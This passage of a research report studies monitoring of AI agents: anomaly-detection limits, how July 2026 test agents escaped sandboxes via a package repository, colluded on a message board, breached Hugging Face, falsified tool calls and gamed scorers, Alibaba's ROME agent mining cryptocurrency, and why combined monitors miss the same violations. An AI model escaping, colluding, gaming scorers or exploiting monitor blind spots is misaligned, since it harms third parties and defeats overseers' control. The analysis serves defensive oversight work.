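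In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher describes a related test and doubts that it would work. Researchers remove some of the AI's actions and predict what two cameras would then show. If the AI had tampered with both cameras, removing half the tampering could leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI had honestly defended the diamond, removing some of its actions would leave the cameras in agreement, whether or not the diamond was still safe. But if the thief tampered with the cameras and the AI protected them, removing half the protection would also make the cameras disagree, so the test would flag an honest defence. The researcher says that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution, and also expects false alarms from much smaller novelties, such as a thief using a different type of drill, although this is hard to test without a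 working algorithm.

### Harm in the trusted examples

A trusted set has to contain good answers that the model reached through good mechanisms, but people can usually check only the answers. If the stray phrase caused some of the trusted approvals, the detector will treat its effect as normal. Other anomaly detectors likewise treat harm as normal when their reference data contains it.

A Mahalanobis detector can weaken quickly as more of its trusted examples use the harmful mechanism. Suppose the mechanism raises one activation by six standard deviations. If no trusted example uses it, a harmful case has a distance of 6. If 5% of trusted examples use it, the mean moves to 0.3 and the standard deviation grows to about 1.65, so the distance falls to (6 − 0.3) / 1.65, or about 3.5. At 20%, the distance is about 1.8, which would not stand out.

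Keenan and colleagues measured a milder effect on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images, the AUROC of their standard score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. They did not test higher levels of contamination.

ARC's theoretical proposal allows up to a fraction ε of the trusted cases to have a bad cause. Any group of causes that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the full set of good causes. A new case raises an alarm if at least one such group fails to explain it.

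Suppose ε is 1%, and the agent's trusted approvals come from emails in 70% of cases, signatures in 29.5% and notes of phone calls in 0.5%. Emails and signatures together explain 99.5%, which is above the required 99%, so the detector flags every approval based on a phone note. But if a stray phrase had caused 2% of the trusted approvals, no group of causes could reach 99% without it, and the detector would accept approvals caused by that phrase. Whether the rule flags a cause therefore depends on how common it was among the trusted approvals, even if it is a bad reason to approve.

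The hardest case is a model that behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. ARC hopes that such a model would change detectably when it betrays its users. During training, its answers vary with what it has worked out about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. During a betrayal, its answers vary with its strategy. The former ARC researcher replies that the model might be acting for its usual reason even then, because it always does whatever best serves its goal. Which view is right depends on how narrowly the detector's designers define a reason. A narrow definition makes the betrayal easier to detect but causes more false alarms when the model does something new but harmless.

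### Planted and naturally arising misbehaviour

Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly when the abnormal mechanism is active. ARC recommended backdoors as a test but called them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wants to draw. It suggested studying behaviours that models already produce in more than one way. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly either because the model lacks the answer or because the model represents the character as lacking it.

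Keenan and colleagues' explanation of their results gives a reason for caution. They argue that a hidden backdoor must rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers, since otherwise the model's ordinary performance would suffer and someone would notice. To check this, they took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and measured how sensitive each answer was to changes in different directions, where a direction is a particular combination of weight changes. For normal answers, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, while for backdoored answers it took 1,605.

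Misbehaviour that arises in training need not be hidden in this way. If human raters reward flattery, for instance, flattering answers improve the model's measured performance. The model might then produce them with much of the same computation it uses for ordinary helpful answers, and the trusted set would probably contain many of them. Neither experiment tested a case like this.

Keenan and colleagues also tested EleutherAI's addition model and separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly. But they kept the original two names and used trusted and test questions of equal difficulty. Johnston and colleagues' detectors also did very well on addition and failed mainly on other subjects. The researchers warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

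### What normal examples cannot teach

A detector that learns only from normal examples also faces a mathematical limit, which Fang, Li and colleagues set out in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). By their definition, a learning method succeeds if, given enough normal examples, it comes as close as desired to the performance of the best detector available. It must do so for every pairing of normal and abnormal data in some family, whatever the share of abnormal cases.

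Success is impossible if normal and abnormal cases overlap in any pairing in the family. The proof assumes that the share of abnormal cases is unknown, and that the available detectors include some with almost no errors on normal data and others with almost no errors on abnormal data. Including one detector that accepts everything and another that flags everything satisfies the second assumption.

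Suppose that 10% of harmless sessions and 50% of harmful ones produce activations in the same region. If 1% of all sessions are harmful, flagging the region misclassifies 9.9% of sessions (0.99 × 10%), while accepting it misclassifies only 0.5% (0.01 × 50%). If half of all sessions are harmful, flagging misclassifies 5% and accepting misclassifies 25%. The best detector therefore depends on how common harmful sessions are, and collecting more normal examples cannot show this because they look the same in both cases.

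Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that no method succeeds on every non-overlapping pairing if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available detectors would flag it.
- The detectors have limited flexibility, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as normal.

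Standard neural networks meet these conditions if there are infinitely many possible inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC under similar conditions, so judging a detector by its rankings instead of its errors does not avoid the problem.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows which further assumptions help. One is that every abnormal case lies more than a known distance τ from all normal ones. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a normal example and flag the rest. It will never miss an abnormal case, and its false alarms will become rarer as it receives more examples. Another option is to assume that normal and abnormal data do not overlap and that the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.

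Even with a gap, the number of examples needed can be very large. If normal values of one activation range from 0 to 10 and τ is 1, five well-placed examples cover the range. If ten such activations vary independently, and distance is the largest difference in any one of them, covering every combination takes 5¹⁰ examples, or almost 10 million. Language models have thousands of activations per layer, but these tend to vary together, which reduces the number of examples needed.

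The impossibility results apply to methods that must work against every abnormal distribution in a broad family, so a detector can still catch a particular backdoor almost perfectly. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. A developer who uses such a detector has to assume something about the harmful computation, such as that its activations lie at least a minimum distance from the trusted ones, and cannot confirm that assumption from normal examples alone.

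## Which signals revealed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned the intrusion, whereas researchers set up most of the misbehaviour in the experiments described so far. The alarms that exposed the agents came from infrastructure telemetry, the routine measurements of a computer system's activity, such as network connections, account changes and outages.

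### The intrusion in outline

OpenAI was using a test, ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download software from a package repository, a shared internal service. They began leaving messages for one another there, and from July 8 they exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they entered Hugging Face's systems with the help of login credentials they had found exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

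*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were trying to trick the test's automatic scorer and looked for clues about it at Hugging Face.

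### Five signals in two months

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describe five occasions on which a person or a sensor picked up the agents' activity:

| Date | What the person or sensor observed | How long activity had run | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Two weeks since the first message | OpenAI reports no halt |
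| June 27 | A sweep of the internal network | Over six weeks since the first message | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | An outage of the package repository | Eight days since agents gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the repository offline and rebuilt it |
| About July 13 | Correlated security events at Hugging Face | About two days since the first data leak | Hugging Face cut off access and replaced credentials |
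| July 19 | Unusual requests to OpenAI's identity system | Eleven days since agents regained internet access | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

An internal team, not an alarm, made the May observation. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered.

On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find services that respond. The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The responders had most of the important facts, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

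The July 5 alarm went off only because the agents had made so many requests that the repository stopped working. A sensor that measures availability cannot distinguish an attack from a full disk, so people had to inspect the repository's accounts and settings. They found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

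### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's anomaly-detection system uses a language model to separate serious security events from daily noise, and the company attributes the detection of the intrusion to the correlation of several signals. Ordinary sensors therefore supplied the evidence, and the language model helped decide what unusual events meant, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The disclosure does not show how much each contributed, and it gives no error rates.

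It also does not give the exact time of the alarm. Published on Thursday, July 16, it dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Wijk and colleagues note that Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents on Monday, July 13. The first confirmed leak of its internal data had occurred early on Saturday.

Two days was a long delay in this attack, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, so about 91% of the actions over those three days took place at the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious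 signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that at least part of the delay was in getting alerts from the sensors to staff.

After the alarm, Hugging Face used language-model agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge split payments. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines.

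The analysis did not identify whose agents they were. That took a second alarm at OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool detected unusual requests to the system that manages accounts and permissions. The requests were part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nobody connected them with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the evaluation five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets.

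The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them. OpenAI reports no alarm of its own between July 8 and 19, so its sensors apparently missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

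### Missing sensors, misread alarms and normal-looking behaviour

Part of the problem was that no monitor was reading the agents' work. OpenAI already used language models to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused that monitoring less on research workloads such as evaluations. Its plans to add sensors on individual machines and set a consistent minimum level of monitoring across research systems suggest that its infrastructure telemetry also had gaps.

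The June 27 alarm was a different kind of failure, because the sensor worked but the staff misjudged what it had found. OpenAI does not explain the decision to continue. Staff may have thought a real warning was harmless because scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

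Knowing which tasks were unsolved could have helped staff judge the alarms. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Giving extra scrutiny to agents stuck on such tasks raises the base rate of misbehaviour among the cases a company reviews, so a larger share of its alarms will be real.

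Some of the behaviour also appeared normal under the available controls. The agents posted their early messages with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a list of permitted destinations would not have flagged these messages, because the repository was on the list. A rule giving agents read-only access to the repository could have flagged them, provided that the log recorded each operation and its result. The labeler would also have had to recognise every way of writing to the repository, since the agents found a new one after OpenAI rebuilt the repository.

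A simple count of writes might have worked without such a rule. In the five days after the new message board appeared, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a service meant for downloading software. A CUSUM chart of hourly writes would probably have shown a change that large quickly, although it could have missed the handful of notes in May. The agents also shared credentials, which would have made it harder to compare any one agent with its own past behavior.

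### Whether other safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Those safeguards were not running at the time, and the claim combines three measures that do different things.

OpenAI had switched off classifiers that, in tests, would have flagged the high-risk answers models give in ExploitGym. Because ExploitGym asks for working attacks, the classifiers would also flag an agent that stayed within the rules. They could have prevented the incident by blocking the whole evaluation, but that doesn't show they could tell an escape from the assigned work.

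Another measure is the set of instructions and software that surrounds OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In preliminary experiments, these reduced the rate at which agents compromised systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level, though this result is about prevention rather than detection.

Auto-review, which is the closest to a monitor, has a second model check any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. OpenAI applied it to records from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. However, OpenAI already knew these runs were connected with an attack, and it reports no false positive rate for agents that followed the rules. With tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, even a rate of 1% could have meant hundreds of false alarms. Auto-review might also have missed the early messages, which needed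 no elevated permissions.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The transcripts make this plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. The researchers suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Future models may be less open about such plans in their reasoning.

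But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. METR and Redwood did not check the claim because their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on one in June.

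The two reports also differ on how far monitors could have relied on the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, though all the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different logs, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. If agents can alter the record that a language-model monitor reads, a firewall or identity system that records their actions separately becomes more valuable.

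### Independent controls and faster responses

OpenAI concludes that a company needs several overlapping controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, and that these should be independent, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them at once. The incident shows how easily controls that seem separate can depend on the same component. The package repository was supposed to keep agents off the internet by supplying software internally, but agents used it to send each other messages and to reach the internet. The secrets that agents read on July 19 also included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, which meant the tool was not independent of the agents it monitored. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

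The company's plans for infrastructure telemetry include:

- sensors on individual machines that look for workload anomalies and attempts to gain higher privileges
- network monitoring for intrusions, data leaving the system and unusual volumes of traffic
- tripwires, which are decoys that only an intruder should touch
- automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work.

A tripwire, such as a decoy placed outside the test, could avoid much of the ambiguity of the June alarm. An agent may have a legitimate reason to scan a network during a hacking test, but it should have no reason to open the decoy.

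OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training runs and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, if the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

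The new default of pausing may matter as much as the new sensors. A network sensor and a reasoning monitor use different evidence, so one may catch what the other misses. But if both alert the same on-call team, and that team assumes attacks are normal during an attack test, the team may dismiss both alarms for the same reason. Pausing by default reduces this shared risk, but it also means more interruptions from false alarms.

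### Firewall alerts during the training of ROME

Alibaba had a similar experience while training ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, reports that the first signal came from security telemetry rather than from training metrics. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

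The team first treated the alerts as a conventional security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the actions behind it. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks included instructions to do either.

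Staff at both companies initially misjudged the evidence. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were responsible but did not think they needed to stop them. Alibaba's staff took the alerts seriously at once but did not suspect the agent. A firewall records which server sent the traffic but not why it was sent, so they could find the cause only by matching the firewall's records with the agent's.

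The case also shows an advantage of telemetry over rules that check tool calls. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a list of permitted hosts could have flagged ROME's outside connection if the agent had opened it through a tool that records the destination. The list would have missed a connection opened inside a shell command, and it would also have missed the use of processors for mining unless that went through a recorded tool call. A firewall inspects the traffic however the agent starts it. Alibaba's training system also restricts each sandbox's network access, so the firewall may have caught traffic that those restrictions let through, although *Let It Flow* does not say which restrictions were active at the time.

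Alibaba's account does not give dates, the number of episodes or the amount of computing power diverted, so readers cannot calculate how long the agent had been active before the first alert. The account also comes from the company that trained the agent.

The two incidents show that ordinary infrastructure telemetry can expose agent misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, but not how often it does so. An incident that triggers no alarm is unlikely to become public, so the known cases overstate the share of incidents that telemetry catches. Neither company reports how many false alarms the same tools raised. The incidents also don't allow a direct comparison with language-model monitors, because OpenAI's expanded reasoning monitor was not yet in place and Alibaba describes no live monitoring of ROME's traces.

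The activity was also unusually conspicuous. Hundreds of agents overloaded a shared service, scanned a network and made strange requests to an identity system, and ROME generated mining traffic. Harm that stays within an agent's normal permissions leaves much less evidence of this kind. When the wholesaler's invoice agent splits a €12,000 payment into three, it uses its usual login and bank connection, so a firewall, an outage alarm and an identity monitor would all detect nothing unusual.

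## The 27-program experiment and the mathematics of shared failure

The case for combining monitors is based on a short calculation. Suppose a company's monitor misses 10% of violations. If the company adds a second monitor that also misses 10%, and investigates whenever either one raises an alarm, it misses only the violations that both monitors miss. If the misses are independent, that is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and a third such monitor would reduce it to 0.1%. But if both monitors miss the same violations, the company still misses 10%.

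Software engineers have studied this problem in programs, rather than monitors, since the 1980s. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a related design for its slats and flaps, with two separately written programs and a mechanism that disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The approach can make a system far more reliable than any single version, provided that the versions fail independently.

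### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results for each input.

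Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out the faults that programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. To work out how often two or more should fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

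P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one program fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

and the probability of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this gives about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

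In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance would have produced about 0.3 shared failures.

A second program was still very useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. If a system could rely on whichever program was right, adding a second would have removed about 98% of failures, but it would have left more than 30 times as many as independence predicts.

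### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers, so these programs failed on borderline cases. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

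Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults. The faults did not come from one university's teaching either, since each involved programs from both universities. In questionnaires, the students named largely the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

Programs could also fail together without sharing a fault. Many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. Two monitors can likewise miss the same trace for different reasons. In a long invoice trace, for example, a language model might lose track of the payments while a formal check's labeler mislabels an approval.

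### The criticism and the reply

The main critics were Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured casual programming by students, not N-version programming as the critics practised it. They objected that the problem was small, the students had no required development method, and 200 tests were too few. In the critics' own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams followed a stricter process. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

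Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200-test check, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had analysed 20 programs from a development process similar to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

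Joseph also objected that the experiment counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, which a vote would expose as a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Monitors that miss the same problem can't even expose it by disagreeing, because each can only flag a case or pass it, so two misses always look like agreement that the case is harmless.

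Knight and Leveson defended a narrow conclusion, that independence did not hold for this problem and that reliability estimates assuming it may therefore be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three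 points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by outvoting the rare bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trios failed 419 times. Those trios failed when at least two of their programs were wrong on the same input.

### When some cases are hard for everyone

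*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why independently written programs can be expected to fail together. The same argument applies to monitors.

Imagine all the monitors that a developer might build by one method, such as writing instructions for a language model. Let θ(x), the difficulty of violation x, be the share of these monitors that would miss it. The developer picks two of them at random, so that the first choice has no influence on the second. The probability that both miss x is then θ(x) · θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all violations, weighted by how common each one is, gives

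joint miss rate = E[θ²].

The variance of the difficulty is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of the simple calculation. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every violation is equally hard to catch. When difficulty varies, monitors built independently will miss the same violations more often than the simple calculation implies.

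Suppose that 90% of violations are easy and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 82% of those. The miss rates are

- for one monitor, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%
- for two monitors, 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%.

The second monitor catches only about a third of the violations the first one misses. If their misses were independent, it would catch nine tenths. Because hard violations make up 82% of the first monitor's misses, the second monitor has about a 68% chance of missing a violation that the first one missed. Adding more monitors of this kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly, and it would take 12 monitors to bring it below 1%.

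Majority voting is even less effective here. If two of three such monitors must flag a case before staff get an alarm, the trio misses 91% of the hard violations, while a single monitor misses 82%. The trio misses 9.3% of all violations. Eckhardt and Lee show that if most versions get an input wrong, adding more versions to the vote makes a wrong result more likely. Acting on any single alarm avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases can together flag up to 2%.

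### When different methods find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the difficulty of violation x for monitors of kind A, such as language models, and θ_B(x) its difficulty for kind B, such as formal checks. If the developer picks one monitor of each kind independently, the probability that both miss x is θ_A(x) · θ_B(x). The covariance of the two difficulties is defined as E[θ_Aθ_B] − E[θ_A] · E[θ_B], so averaging over all violations gives

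joint miss rate = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the violations that are hard for one kind of monitor tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer violations than it would if the two monitors failed independently.

Suppose that monitor B also misses 2% of its easy violations and 82% of its hard ones, but that its hard 10% is a different 10%. Then 80% of violations are easy for both monitors, and the remaining 20% are hard for exactly one. The joint miss rate is

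0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.36%.

In practice the hard groups may partly overlap, and the benefit depends heavily on how much:

| Share of A's hard violations that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 6.8% |
| Half | 3.6% |
| A tenth, as chance would produce | 1.0% |
| None | 0.36% |

This is the strongest argument for mixing kinds of monitor, because it relies on the monitors finding different cases hard rather than assuming that their overall misses are independent. We have reason to expect such differences, because long traces are harder for a language model than for a program that adds up payments, while an ambiguously worded approval is harder for a fixed rule.

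A short proof also shows that mixing is a fairly safe choice. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so its average isn't either. Expanding it gives

E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A mixed pair therefore never has a higher joint miss rate than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still miss more than the better of those two pairs. If A misses 2% of every type of violation and B misses 50%, two monitors of kind A together miss 0.04%, while one of each kind together miss 1%.

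Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the model to methods of finding faults, which resemble monitors more closely than the 27 programs do. In an experiment on simulated railway signalling software, 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. The researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs. From the share of students who missed each fault, they calculated what pairs would miss:

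| | Two code readers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair was best for both programs, but it did better than independence would predict only for the second. In that program, 15% of code readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of code readers and 28% of testers missed another. With only eight faults per program, the difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

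Superficial differences between programs are not enough to make their failures independent. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Majority votes among three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% if one model had written all three. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

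### An attacker can choose the cases

Both formulas average over a fixed mix of cases. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can change the mix.

Suppose the two monitors' hard groups overlap only by chance, so that 1% of violations are hard for both and the joint miss rate is 1%. If an attacker learns which violations are hard for both and attempts only those, the joint miss rate rises to 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, although neither monitor has changed. Against such an attacker, the company should look at the largest value of θ_A(x) · θ_B(x), not the average. If no violation is hard for both monitors, that value is 0.82 × 0.02, or 1.6%, so the pair still protects well.

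In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability models remain valid for security, including intrusion detection. A company can treat an attacker's choices as an uncertain mix of cases, but past accidents are a poor guide to that mix.

The mix can also shift without an attacker. An agent that tries another route each time it is blocked, as the transaction agents in Dantas and colleagues' review often did, will tend to end up on a route that the monitors miss, even if it knows nothing about them.

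### Shared inputs and labelers

Monitors that use different methods may still depend on the same evidence. Suppose that the pair with separate hard groups reads a single log, and that the log omits the decisive event in 5% of violations. Both monitors miss all of these, so the joint miss rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0036 ≈ 5.3%,

about 15 times the original 0.36%. Both difficulties equal 1 for the missing events, which makes the covariance positive again.

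A shared labeler has a similar effect. If a formal check gets its facts from a language model, a misleading message can cause both the check and a language-model monitor that reads the same trace to fail. The second monitor in Ferrando's incident-response test avoided this problem by reading the report instead of relying on its label.

### Measuring joint misses

The two models explain why monitors fail together, but they are hard to use to predict how a particular pair will perform. Estimating the difficulty of a single case would require many independently developed versions, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. The models also describe averages over all the versions developers might have produced, and a particular combination can differ from the average. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some combinations of three programs were considerably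 less reliable than some single programs.

A company can instead test its own pair of monitors on known violations and count how many both miss. If at least one monitor catches every violation in a random sample of about 300, the company can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate for that mix of violations is below 1%. But if 1% of violations are hard for both monitors, a sample of 300 will contain only about three of them, so a company worried about attackers has to search for such cases deliberately.

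## What a second kind of monitor adds to a language model

A company that already uses a language-model monitor can add a second language model or a monitor that works in a different way. The better choice depends on how many of the first monitor's misses each option would catch and how many extra false alarms it would raise.

### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used data from 349 models that answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

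On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for those factors.

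Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since a tempting wrong answer would attract careful people too. Whatever the cause, monitors that are unreliable on the same cases leave the same gap in coverage.

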